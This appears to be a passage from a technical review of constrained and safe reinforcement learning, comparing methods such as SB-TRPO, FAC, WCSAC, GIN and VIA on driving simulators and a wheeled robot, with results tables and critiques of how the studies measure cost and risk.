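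The strictest cost budget is zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that this is the right target when any violation is a catastrophe, but that existing methods either remain unsafe or barely perform the task. They trace part of the problem to how algorithms reduce cost. In their example, the agent can enter a state where one action is dangerous and another is safe and rewarding. While over budget, CPO makes whatever small policy change reduces cost fastest, which is never to enter the state more often. If the initial policy enters the state with 10 percent probability, the agent can never earn more than 10 percent of the best safe return.

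Wagner and colleagues require each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the reward. They prove that this method converges to the best zero-cost policy, if one exists, in finite problems with exact updates. So agents under a strict budget lose some of their return because of how they learn, not because of the constraint itself.

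### Driving simulators

Driving tests usually report collisions or average costs instead of tail costs, but they show how caution affects task performance. In *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), Zhang and colleagues compared five off-policy methods on two simulated driving tasks, all built on TD3, an actor-critic method without an entropy bonus. SpeedLimit rewards fast driving but adds a cost above 1.5 metres per second. MetaDrive is a traffic simulator with a cost for collisions and for leaving the road.

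| Method | SpeedLimit: reward / cost | MetaDrive: success rate / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Layer (corrects each unsafe action) | 652 / 76.3 | 73% / 12.9 |
| Recovery RL (a backup policy takes over) | 624 / 187.1 | 78% / 14.2 |
| Single multiplier | 566 / 7.3 | 74% / 9.2 |
| FAC | 632 / 7.8 | 68% / 3.3 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | 685 / 5.4 | 73% / 4.3 |

On MetaDrive, FAC's separate multipliers reduced the average cost by 64 percent compared with a single multiplier, but the success rate fell by six percentage points. On SpeedLimit, FAC earned more reward than the single multiplier at nearly the same cost, so it was not always the more conservative method.

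Zhang and colleagues' Exact Penalty Optimization replaces the multiplier network with a fixed weight of 5 on any predicted cost above the limit. Its results were close to FAC's on MetaDrive and better on SpeedLimit. A fixed penalty also worked well for OQ-SAC in locomotion, but Zhang and colleagues still recommend searching for a suitable weight on each task.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *GIN*, compared WCSAC with plain SAC over five seeds in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. WCSAC reduced the share of trips ending in a collision from 44 to 35 percent and raised the success rate from 48 to 54 percent, but its successful trips took 18 percent longer.

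Yoo and colleagues blame the sparse cost signal, which is zero except in a collision. They argue that this makes the variance small, so CVaR is close to the mean. But CVaR would be close to the mean only if the critic underestimated the variance. For a cost of 1 with a probability of 1 percent, the Gaussian formula at α = 0.1 gives a CVaR of 0.18, 18 times the mean.

The paper's own method, GIN, adds costs for predicted collisions and a neural network that represents how nearby vehicles interact. It raised success to 76 percent and shortened successful trips. Most of the gain came from the network. With it, the agent succeeded in 71 percent of trips without a safety constraint and in 74 percent with WCSAC's constraint.

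### A physical robot

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called VIA on a small wheeled robot that drives between eight cylinders. Each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle has a cost of 1, and coming within 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the episode. All the methods were built on TD3 and trained with five seeds.

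| Method | Success | Collisions | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no constraint | 76.7% | 15.0% | not reported |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 |
| RCPO (penalty subtracted from the reward) | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 |
| WCSAC | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 |
| VIA | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 |

Lowering VIA's risk level α from 0.9 to 0.1 made it more cautious and raised its success rate from 86 to 98.3 percent, because a collision ends the trip in failure. In Safety Gym, by contrast, a robot can cut through a hazard and still collect its reward.

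Mean cost again ranked the policies differently from other safety measures. RCPO had the lowest mean cost but more collisions than VIA. He et al. also calculated which actions each policy might take if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, and checked a sample of those actions for collisions within one control step. VIA passed this check in 99.1 percent of states and RCPO in 97.4 percent.

The comparison has weaknesses. SAC-Lagrangian had more than twice as many collisions as the unconstrained algorithm, which suggests poor tuning. VIA's multiplier also does not enforce a true CVaR limit, because it compares the budget with the sum of the mean episode cost and the 90th percentile. If a robot has a 5 percent chance of an episode cost of 200 and otherwise incurs no cost, the mean is 10 and the 90th percentile is 0. Their sum meets VIA's budget of 10, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100.

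He and colleagues then ran the trained VIA policy 500 times on a real Jackal robot in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. It succeeded in 90 percent of trials and collided in 8 percent, almost five times the simulated collision rate. They report no success or collision rates for the other methods on the real robot, so the trials do not show how much of VIA's advantage carries over to hardware.
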